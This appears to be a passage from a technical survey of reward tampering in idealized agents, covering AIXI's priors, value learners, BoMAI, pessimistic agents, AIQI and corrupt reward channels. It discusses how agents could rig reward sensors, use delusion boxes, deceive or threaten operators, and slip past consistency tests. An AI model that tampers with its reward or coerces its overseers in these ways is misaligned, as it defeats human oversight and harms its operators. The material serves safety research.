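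The agent may take only such actions. Enforcing this restriction requires only the ability to query the agent's probabilities, so designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's representation of the world.

The proof that the constraint removes the incentive takes two lines. For any permitted action, the average of the agent's updated beliefs about $u$ is

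$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The first step replaces $B$ with $C$, as the constraint allows, and writes out Bayes' rule. The factor $C(r\mid s,u)$ is 1 for the one reward that $u$ gives in state $s$ and 0 for all others, so it adds up to 1. This is conservation of expected ethics, holding separately in every state. Putting it into the value formula gives

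$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer affects how the agent ranks its permitted actions. The agent scores the states they lead to using its prior beliefs about what is good, just as a utility agent would.

An agent that maximized this last formula directly would never learn if $C(u)$ stayed fixed. If its designers updated $C(u)$ after each reward, its utility function would change slightly at every step, and it would try to stop the updates for the same reason Everitt's realistic agent did. The constrained agent's definition uses the updated beliefs from the start, so learning doesn't conflict with its goal.

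### The chess example

Everitt and Hutter give an example small enough to check by hand. The agent can steer a game to a neutral position or to a loss, and it can set its sensor in any way. Neither of the two candidate utility functions depends on the sensor.

| Candidate | Prior belief | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unconstrained agent predicts that if it loses on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only $u_2$ gives 1 there, so the agent also predicts that it will become certain that $u_2$ is true and that it will have done perfectly by $u_2$.

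| Action | Unconstrained agent | Constrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | not permitted |

Fixing the sensor at 1 fails the test because the agent then expects a report of 1 with certainty, while its beliefs about utility give that report a probability of 1/3. Without the fixed sensor, a loss has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

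A plain reward maximizer would benefit from a rigged sensor in either position, but this agent has to lose to benefit from one. In the neutral position, both candidate utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent assigns probability zero to a report of 1, and Bayes' rule is undefined if it receives one. The equivalence with reward maximization requires $C(r\mid s) > 0$.

### Twenty states and four sensors

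Everitt and Hutter also implemented the design in a small program. Its world has 20 states, made up of five inner states with four sensor settings each. The sensor can report the reward accurately, flip its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. There are seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions built from constants, straight lines and sine waves. The agent chooses which state to go to.

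The reward maximizer always chose a state whose sensor reported 3. The constrained agent inferred its beliefs about utility from two states with honest sensors, then chose among consistency-preserving actions. Under most settings, those actions led only to states with honest sensors. Even the sign-flipping sensor usually failed the consistency test, because the prior favored some candidate utility functions over others.

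The run confirms the algebra and shows that a program can apply the constraint, but it is weak evidence that the constraint would work elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter built the agent's reward predictions from a correct description of what each sensor setting does, and they concede that designers will rarely have such a description. They note that a designer who had one could make the agent maximize the inner reward directly and would hardly need the constraint.

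### Tampering that passes

The test compares probabilities, so a distortion that doesn't change them passes. Everitt and Hutter name two distortions in their chess example: a sensor that swaps 1 and −1, and one that always reports 0. Under their definition, an action with either distortion is consistency-preserving only in the neutral position, where an undistorted sensor always reports 0, although they write that all such actions are. In the lost position, the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the constant sensor would report 0, which neither candidate utility function allows.

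The swap can do harm under a different prior. If the agent gives each candidate a probability of 1/2, a swapped sensor reports 1 and −1 equally often, as an unaltered one would, so the action passes in the lost position too. The judge then issues −1, the agent reads 1, and it becomes certain that it should lose.

The forum post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* gives a starker version, about an agent that learns its values by asking people. The agent could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. Neither robot biases the answer in a direction the agent can foresee, so both satisfy conservation of expected ethics.

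Everitt and Hutter argue that the theorem leaves the agent with nothing to gain from such tricks. They assume that an agent deludes itself only deliberately, and only when it has an incentive. Tampering usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else, and altering a signal can never make it more informative. But a swap loses no information, so the agent's only reason to prefer the original sensor is the effort of rewiring it.

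The assumption also has to cover distortions that the agent didn't choose. If a wire comes loose or a rival alters the sensor, the agent still treats each report as accurate and learns the wrong utility function. Everitt and Hutter don't claim to prevent this, and later work on corrupt-reward decision processes assumes that the channel may already be wrong.

### What changes with a second action

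In the theorem the agent acts once, receives one reward and stops, so it has no decision left to make by the time it has learned anything. An agent that goes on acting can use what it has learned, which gives it a new reason to tamper.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with another game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function will favor whichever side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that makes the reward function favor the opponent instead. Flipping the switch doesn't change the odds that the reward function will favor white, which remain even. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 60% of its games when trying to win and could lose 99% of them on purpose, flipping the switch raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99.

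Armstrong had noticed the gap in 2015 and proposed a stronger rule, requiring the expectation to stay the same given any fact, not only overall. The switch breaks this rule because, given that the coin lands heads and the agent plays white, flipping the switch changes the probability that white ought to win from 1 to 0. But Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, and suspected that the rule might be too strict to be useful. Armstrong and colleagues later called for an "uninfluenceable" learning process, meaning one in which facts about the environment alone determine the reward function.

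Armstrong also proposed a cruder design that doesn't use probabilities over utility functions. When the programmers replace utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent receives a constant that makes up the difference in expected utility. If it expected 6 by keeping $u$ and expects 2 under $v$, it receives 4, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or by bringing it about. However, the agent doesn't care about what it will later value. It would sacrifice any amount of that for a slight gain now, and it may have no motive to maintain its own update mechanism.

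Everitt and Hutter listed the extension to many steps as an open question. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) returns to agents that act on a whole history, classifies their sources of misalignment, and describes remedies for each type.

### Getting the two beliefs to agree

The constraint also presupposes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is honest. Otherwise it would forbid honest actions along with the tampering.

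Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring $C$ from $B$ in a few states where the designers know the sensor is honest. In the chess example, one such state is enough. If the agent assigns probability 2/3 to an honest sensor reporting −1 after a loss, then $u_1$ must have probability 2/3, because no other candidate gives −1 there. The neutral position would reveal nothing, because both candidates give 0. In general, each honest state gives a set of linear equations for the unknown prior, and a designer needs at least as many states as the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards. For the toy program that ratio is 10/7, so the minimum was two well-chosen states.

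This works for a short list of candidates that includes one close to the truth. With a richer set, the match will probably be imperfect, but the constraint requires exact equality in every state an action might lead to. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a state with a broken sensor violates it, so an agent in a messy world might have no permitted actions.

Loosening the test allows some tampering again. If the two probabilities may differ by up to $\delta$, the agent in the lost position could rig its sensor to turn some of the −1s into 1s, raising the chance of seeing a 1 from 1/3 to 1/3 + $\delta$. Losing is then worth −1/3 + 2$\delta$, which is more than honest play is worth when $\delta$ is above 1/6. A tighter tolerance would be safe in this example, but the safe level depends on how much better honest play is than the alternatives, which the designers may not know.

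Everitt and Hutter leave open how much approximation the theorem allows. They also raise the possibility that two Solomonoff-style priors, one over computable environments and one over computable utility functions, agree closely enough without any fitting. They don't show that such a pair exists.

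## How the universal prior changes what these agents do

Everitt and Hutter's constraint requires two priors that agree with each other, but ordinary AIXI depends just as much on its single prior. That prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and although this choice makes little difference to a predictor, it can make AIXI useless.

### Mistakes that the data never correct

A program written for one universal machine also runs on any other with a translator. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to the shortest version of any program. The number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Leike and Hutter explain in their paper on bad universal priors that switching machines therefore raises this limit only by a constant.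 The predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so programs that predict badly soon lose their weight.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose the prior gives a lot of weight to a program that predicts a fatal shock from the right lever. An agent that always pulls the left lever to avoid the shock will never see evidence against that prediction. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no equivalent of the predictor's guarantee, and they construct two priors that show how badly AIXI can perform.

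Their indifference prior makes AIXI's choices arbitrary. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and, in the simplest case, two actions. The first $m$ bits of every program form a key, with one bit per step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. All keys are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results from either action. Seeing the result of step 1 doesn't help with step 2, which has its own bit. AIXI therefore gives every policy the same value and may follow any of them.

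This machine is contrived. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it has no programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime is longer than the key. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness, since a predictor isn't guaranteed to make fewer than 1,000 mistakes on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits. Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss.

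### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever". Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

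Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. The weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$ after rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the left lever gives 0.3 per step, and that the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts 0.9 per step for the right one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the environment where the right lever gives 0 has weight 10/11, and $\xi$ has weight 1/11. The left lever gives 0.3 in both environments, so its expected reward is 0.3 per step. The right lever's expected reward is $\tfrac{10}{11}\times0+\tfrac1{11}\times0.9\approx0.08$, so the agent pulls left. Even if $\xi$ predicted the maximum reward forever for the right lever, its expected reward would be only about 0.09 per step.

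As long as the agent pulls left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so each observation supports both equally and the weights stay at 10/11 and 1/11, even after a million more pulls. Meanwhile, the agent may become very good at predicting what the left lever does.

| $\varepsilon$ | Weight of $\nu$ | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.01 | Left |
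| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.08 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.18 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Right |

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI follows $\pi$ at every step where it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so, so it deviates only when $\pi$ has become nearly worthless. In the case with $\varepsilon=0.1$, if the left lever's reward fell to 0.05, the agent would risk hell for the right lever's 0.08.

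The machine behind this prior needn't be very strange. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is four bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and would hardly affect prediction. Describing the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes roughly as many bits as describing both the ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy such as "always pull left" takes few bits to describe. A designer could insist on short translators in both directions, but would still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine by calculating which machines others simulate most easily, but the calculation has no stable answer.

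In one example, AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but does worse than chance. A prior built around a policy that gets every third bit right keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, while coin flips would average 1/2.

The problem also arises with sets of hypotheses smaller than AIXI's. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a version of the result that doesn't need the mixture itself to be one of the hypotheses. The proof gives each environment a twin that behaves the same under $\pi$ but leads to hell after any departure, then moves most of the weight to the twins. Leike and Hutter name an exception. A Bayesian agent eventually becomes optimal if it can get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, and its planning horizon keeps growing.

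Aslanides's agent that never left its corner was a small test of this result. Since the penalty for a trap was five times the penalty for waiting, the agent would have moved only if it thought a trap less than 20% likely, even if moving carried no other penalty. The run shows that a limited planner that samples possible futures can get stuck as the ideal agent does, and that a fairly mild hell is enough to cause this. It doesn't measure how often such beliefs would arise, because Aslanides supplied them.

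### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property among all computable environments. For example, suppose one policy resigns every chess game at once and a rival plays on. Some computable environment reproduces the situation in which the two first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever for resigning and 0 forever for anything else. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. The same construction works against any rival.

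AIXI also has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It is the value of a policy averaged over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$$

The weights $w_\nu$ come from a universal prior, so a different universal Turing machine gives different scores. AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around a terrible policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. Changing the measure can also give AIXI a low score. For example, suppose the measure gives weight 0.999 to an environment where the reward is 1 forever if the agent's first action is "left" and 0 forever otherwise. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and AIXI scores below 0.001 if its first action is "right". For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal prior also puts the policy of doing nothing within $\varepsilon$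 of the maximum score.

Genewein and colleagues' claim that AIXI is the upper bound on machine intelligence is true by definition once the prior is fixed. Leike and Hutter show that the claim means little before then, and they call AIXI "a relative theory". Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but it is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal. Of the standards they compare, only weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, nontrivial and independent of that choice. The BayesExp agent meets this standard, but it must explore at great risk to do so.

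### Boxes and death under different priors

In Ring and Orseau's argument, AIXI switches to the delusion box once its probability $P$ that the box exists is high enough. $P$ depends on the evidence and the prior. A dogmatic prior built around an honest policy makes this threshold irrelevant. Even if the ordinary mixture $\xi$ assigned probability 1 to the box working, using it would be worth at most 0.09 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, so an agent earning 0.3 honestly would not use it. A dogmatic prior built around a policy that rewires the sensor at the first step would instead make AIXI rewire the sensor.

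A dogmatic prior could keep AIXI to an honest policy, but designers would have to write that policy first, and AIXI would only copy it. AIXI would start making its own choices when it expected almost no further reward from the policy. This could happen at a bad time, such as when its operators had decided to stop giving it reward.

The same freedom affects whether AIXI avoids death. Martin and colleagues showed that death has the same value as a reward of 0 forever, so a program that simply stops after any departure from $\pi$ deters the agent as well as hell does. This works only if rewards aren't negative. Suppose that the left lever gives a reward of −0.5 and the right one −0.9, and that the agent assigns probability 10/11 to dying if it pulls the right one. Pulling right then has a value of about −0.08, which is higher than −0.5, so the agent pulls right.

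Hutter's suggestion that fear of dying would keep AIXI from hacking its reward therefore holds only if the prior gives enough weight to programs in which hacking is fatal. The agent can't get that weight from experience unless it learns about the danger from something it survives.

### Programs with inhabitants

Leike and Hutter deliberately chose bad priors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that an ordinary universal prior may also distort important decisions, because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings who want to influence those decisions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument and the main objections.

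The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning can therefore receive only a small penalty, if the laws and starting conditions are simple. Such a program could predict what a camera on Earth will record by simulating our universe and picking out that camera, though specifying which camera may take many bits.

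Other short programs each simulate a different universe and output bits from an easily described place in it. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. They could discover that their physics is simple and conclude that anyone who uses a universal prior will treat what happens in the easily described places as a prediction. They could then work out what a decision-maker in another universe has observed and write the same data in those places. The program that simulates their universe would predict the decision-maker's observations correctly and keep its weight. At an important moment, they would write something else to steer the decision.

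Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules and can form very complex patterns, to estimate how short such a program might be. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have got it down to 6 bytes in one language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for where to read the output, which makes about 16 bytes, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. By comparison, he estimates that it takes a million bytes or more to single out an important decision made with a universal prior.

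The beings can also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to a billion, where the version of the prior favors them, and about only one decision in a thousand. Together these factors gain them 30 to 40 bits over a program that treats all cases alike.

A predictor misled in this way recovers quickly, because the program loses its weight as soon as a prediction turns out wrong. The argument matters for predictors only if a single wrong prediction does lasting damage. Xu's example is a prediction about which program people should write and run next. AIXI could be worse off, since its hypotheses also predict rewards. If the beings' program predicts zero reward after some action, AIXI may avoid that action and never find out that the prediction was false, which would amount to a dogmatic prior that nobody designed.

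### How strong the argument is

Beings inside a program can't see its output, so they don't know which places in their universe it reads. They also appear long after the simplest places have begun to produce output. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest program has the same problem, because it has to describe one particular camera at one particular time. The manipulators' program only needs to be simple relative to other programs that predict equally well, and the manipulators can write their message in many places at once.

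In Xu's account, the inhabitants come up with the plan to cheat, so the program needs no extra bits for it. This addresses another objection, that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that never cheats. The objection would hold if the cheating were an extra instruction.

The beings might still find that simulating other universes in detail takes too much computation. Their efforts might also cancel out if different civilizations wanted different things. Xu replies that the simplest civilization may have most of the weight, or that 100 equally simple ones could each try with a probability of 1%.

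Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from skepticism to partial agreement because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It has no built-in reason to expect data from a robot's camera rather than from the inside of a star, so a program that models the real world directly needs extra bits to specify the camera. A program that models a universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers can omit much of that information, because the inhabitants' choice of what to simulate already narrows down where the data comes from.

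Wyeth also notes that the argument works only if the other universe is simple, evolves intelligent life fairly early and has a lot of computing power, and if its inhabitants care about influencing other universes. Moments simple enough to serve as the point of intervention also become rarer over time, so a predictor that sees no interventions gradually learns that it probably isn't in a manipulated simulation. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

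Nobody has exhibited such a program, and the estimates of its length are guesses. The argument requires only that one exists, so it is hard to refute or confirm. It is also unclear how much the argument depends on the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that it depends little on Solomonoff induction. According to a review posted under Xu's article, the problem arises for any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such an agent might find that "someone is simulating me" explains its observations in fewer bits than ordinary physics plus its own location.

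Several proposed remedies change the prior. A speed prior also penalizes running time, so it gives less weight to programs that simulate billions of years of evolution. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's reply that a fast program may still search for and run a slower one with aims of its own. Choosing the universal machine at random would make it harder for outsiders to know which version of the prior to target. One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to consider only programs below a fixed length and running time, which preserves the limit on prediction errors. Another answers that this would exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because they take far too long to run. The search might instead settle on a different prediction program, which could have its own goals and make false predictions to serve them.

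### BoMAI and the penalty on memory

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter also penalize the resources that a hypothesis uses, but for a different reason. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), they describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that has no reason to seek power over the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It acts in episodes of fixed length and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so BoMAI can influence the outside world only after it has received the last reward it is trying to maximize. If its world-model captures this, it has no incentive to seek money or allies outside the room.

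The agent might not understand it. Suppose that the operator types each reward into a computer, which sends a copy to an archive outside after the episode. The past data fit two models equally well:

- The reward is the number that the operator types.
- The reward is the number that ends up in the archive.

An agent that believes the archive model would have a reason to influence the archive through the operator, perhaps by persuading him to change it once he leaves the room. The agent can't tell the two models apart by observation as long as the numbers match. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later based their argument about reward tampering on a similar pair of models.

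BoMAI's prior separates them by how much memory they use. A model that predicts what will be in the archive has to track events outside the room as well as inside, which takes more memory. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number $\beta$ below 1 for each unit of memory it uses, so it favors the model that leaves out the outside world.

Suppose the archive model needs 10 more units of memory but its program is 15 bits shorter. Without a memory penalty, the shorter program gives it $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times the weight of the typed-number model. With $\beta=0.5$, the memory penalty reduces its weight by a factor of 1,024, so it still has 32 times the weight of the typed-number model. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is a factor of ten billion, and the typed-number model has about 300,000 times the weight of the archive model.

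BoMAI explores by handing some episodes to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from them. The mentor's judgment replaces random or curious actions that might destroy an agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. Their main theorem is that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward BoMAI will act only on models in which reward doesn't depend on the outside world.

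The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that every accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. The second assumption is plausible for a model that must simulate a whole city while the door is closed, but less so for one that only needs to remember a number until the operator goes home. The theorem gives no date by which the dangerous models will have dropped out, and designers couldn't easily tell whether their $\beta$ was small enough. The room must also be sealed, since a radio signal through the wall would let the agent act outside before the episode ended.

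BoMAI can still hijack its reward, since it would gain by deceiving or threatening the operator inside the room, or by taking over the keyboard. But the design removes the motive to protect the reward signal in the future, which is one reason hijacking is dangerous to everyone else. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer locks out its operators to secure many more steps of reward, whereas BoMAI gains nothing from steps after the episode ends.

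### Pessimism about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used something very like the dogmatic prior's hell. Their agent ranks its models by current weight and keeps adding models from the top of the list until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which here measures pessimism. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest.

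Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent's leading model predicts 0.9 for an untried action. Another model, whose program is 10 bits longer, matches the same past but predicts that the untried action leads to a reward of 0 forever. The shorter model therefore has a weight of 1,024/1,025, and the longer one has a weight of 1/1,025.

| Agent | Models it considers | Familiar action | New action |
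|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | both, by weight | 0.6 | 0.899 |
| Pessimistic, $\beta=0.99$ | the leading one | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pessimistic, $\beta=0.9995$ | both, taking the worst | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the more pessimistic agent avoids the new action, and its designers didn't have to list that action as forbidden. If the agent's class of models includes, for every model, a version that differs only in predicting a bad outcome after an unprecedented event, past data can never rule out that version, because the event hasn't happened yet. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like, never cause an unprecedented event of a given kind.

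A pessimistic agent treats rewiring its own reward sensor as unprecedented if it has never seen this done, so pessimism is one of the few defenses against a delusion box that don't require a model of the box. But an agent that only avoided new things would learn very little, so this one also has a mentor and hands over control when its own prospects look worse than the mentor's. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control goes to 0. Anything the mentor does sets a precedent, so if the mentor bypasses the reward sensor even once for maintenance, pessimism no longer protects against the agent doing the same.

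It is hard to judge in advance how pessimistic the agent must be. If the gloomy twin were 20 bits longer instead of 10, $\beta$ would have to be above 0.999999. An agent that pessimistic also considers many other unlikely disasters, and it may depend on its mentor for a long time.

### Exploring in spite of the prior

Both of these agents rely on a person to explore. In other repairs, the agent explores by itself, which overcomes a dogmatic prior but is riskier. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names Thompson sampling as one such repair. The agent picks an environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current weight. It acts for a while as if that environment were true, then picks again.

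In the lever example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, AIXI never pulls the right lever. A Thompson sampler picks hell with probability 10/11 and the ordinary mixture with probability 1/11, and it pulls the right lever when it picks the mixture. The chance that it has never done so falls to 15% after 20 picks and to under 1% after 50. The first pull permanently rules out hell if hell was imaginary, but puts the agent in hell if it was real.

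Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, build random exploration into a new kind of universal agent, AIQI. Unlike AIXI, AIQI has no model of the environment and doesn't plan. It directly predicts how much reward it will collect if it takes a given action and then continues as usual, and it nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without a model, but all earlier universal agents with proofs of optimality used one.

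AIQI's prior gives weights to programs that predict this total, called the return. The agent divides the range of possible returns into $M$ levels and counts only the next $H$ steps, because it can't wait forever to check a prediction. It still learns an action's return only $H$ steps later, so it trains on the returns from every $N$th step, where $N \ge H$. At each step, it picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$.

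Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the designers want $\varepsilon=0.1$, the conditions for this guarantee require at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps, a spacing $N$ of at least 104 steps, and no more than one random action per 1,000 steps. At that maximum rate, an AIQI with two levers would still pull the right-hand one about once every 2,000 steps, even if it was sure that lever was terrible.

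The theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the programs AIQI considers must include the correct predictor of its returns. This requirement is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device.

AIQI also does badly in some cases where AIXI does well. When AIQI learns from a history that someone else produced, it predicts what each action would earn if that person kept choosing the actions afterwards. An AIQI that has watched only beginners play chess may rate a good opening move as poor, because beginners play badly after it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in such cases even when some policy would succeed. AIXI would then succeed too, by a result Hutter proved in 2002.

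Kim and Lee hope that AIQI will help show which features of a universal agent matter for safety, but they don't apply it to reward hijacking. Their theorem still has an implication for reward hijacking, because AIQI comes close to maximizing observed reward. Suppose the delusion box gives a reward of 1 per step and stays within reach, while honest work gives 0.5. An agent that eventually falls short of the best value by no more than 0.1 must then end up using the box, even though it has no model of the world and never planned to find the box.

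## Learning from a reward channel that may be corrupted

Everitt and Hutter's value learner had no reason to corrupt its own reward signal, but it had no defense against a signal that was wrong for another reason, such as a loose wire. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can still learn when some of its rewards may be false. The paper uses the usual model in reinforcement learning, a finite decision process, instead of universal agents. In this model, the world has a fixed list of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.

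### True and observed reward

A corrupt-reward Markov decision process is a tuple

$$\langle S,A,\mathcal R,T,\dot R,C\rangle$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are finite sets of states and actions, $\mathcal R$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The true reward of a state is $\dot R(s)$. The corruption function $C$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

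$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Suppose a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads 1. In that state, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. In states where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged.

The definition also covers cases that don't involve tampering. In 2016, for example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

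Corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary noise. If a sensor randomly adds or subtracts 0.2, the errors average out over many visits, but in the shower the sensor reads 1 on every visit, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They use the worst-case regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

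### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor works in world 1 and reverses every reward in world 2. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share $f$ of its time in the shower, it earns a true reward of $f$ per step in world 1 and $1-f$ in world 2. It therefore misses at least half of the available reward in one of the two worlds. Choosing where to go by coin flip limits the loss to exactly half, while always choosing the same place risks losing all of it.

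The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with one that has the same observed rewards but true reward $1-\dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

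Their positive results therefore assume limited corruption, meaning that the designers may know certain states are safe and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but the shower and boat race examples violate that assumption.

### Why uncertainty doesn't save the agent

An agent that treats observed reward as evidence, as in value reinforcement learning, would leave the shower if it learned that the reward reading there was false. But it may have no way to learn this, even if it knows that few states are corrupt.

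Suppose there are four rooms, at most two of them corrupt:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

After visiting every room, an agent that thinks corruption is unlikely settles in D. If A and D are corrupt, it earns 0.25 per step forever when it could earn 1. A more suspicious agent might settle in C, but then A and C could be the corrupt rooms. With $n$ rooms, the regret per step can reach $1-1/n$, or 0.99 for 100 rooms, which is as bad as for a plain reward maximizer.

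Everitt and colleagues prove this for environments they deliberately made easy. The agent can't get trapped, it can stay in any state, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The result holds for almost any prior.

This is a worst-case result, so an agent with accurate beliefs about where corruption occurs could still do well on average. Everitt and colleagues defend using the worst case by pointing out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

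### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts the false reading in the shower. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about a randomly chosen state $s'$. The report may be blank if $s$ gives no information about $s'$.

Suppose the robot's house has four rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. In every room, it eventually hears about all four:

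| Robot's location | Report on hall | Report on kitchen | Report on study | Report on shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Study | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

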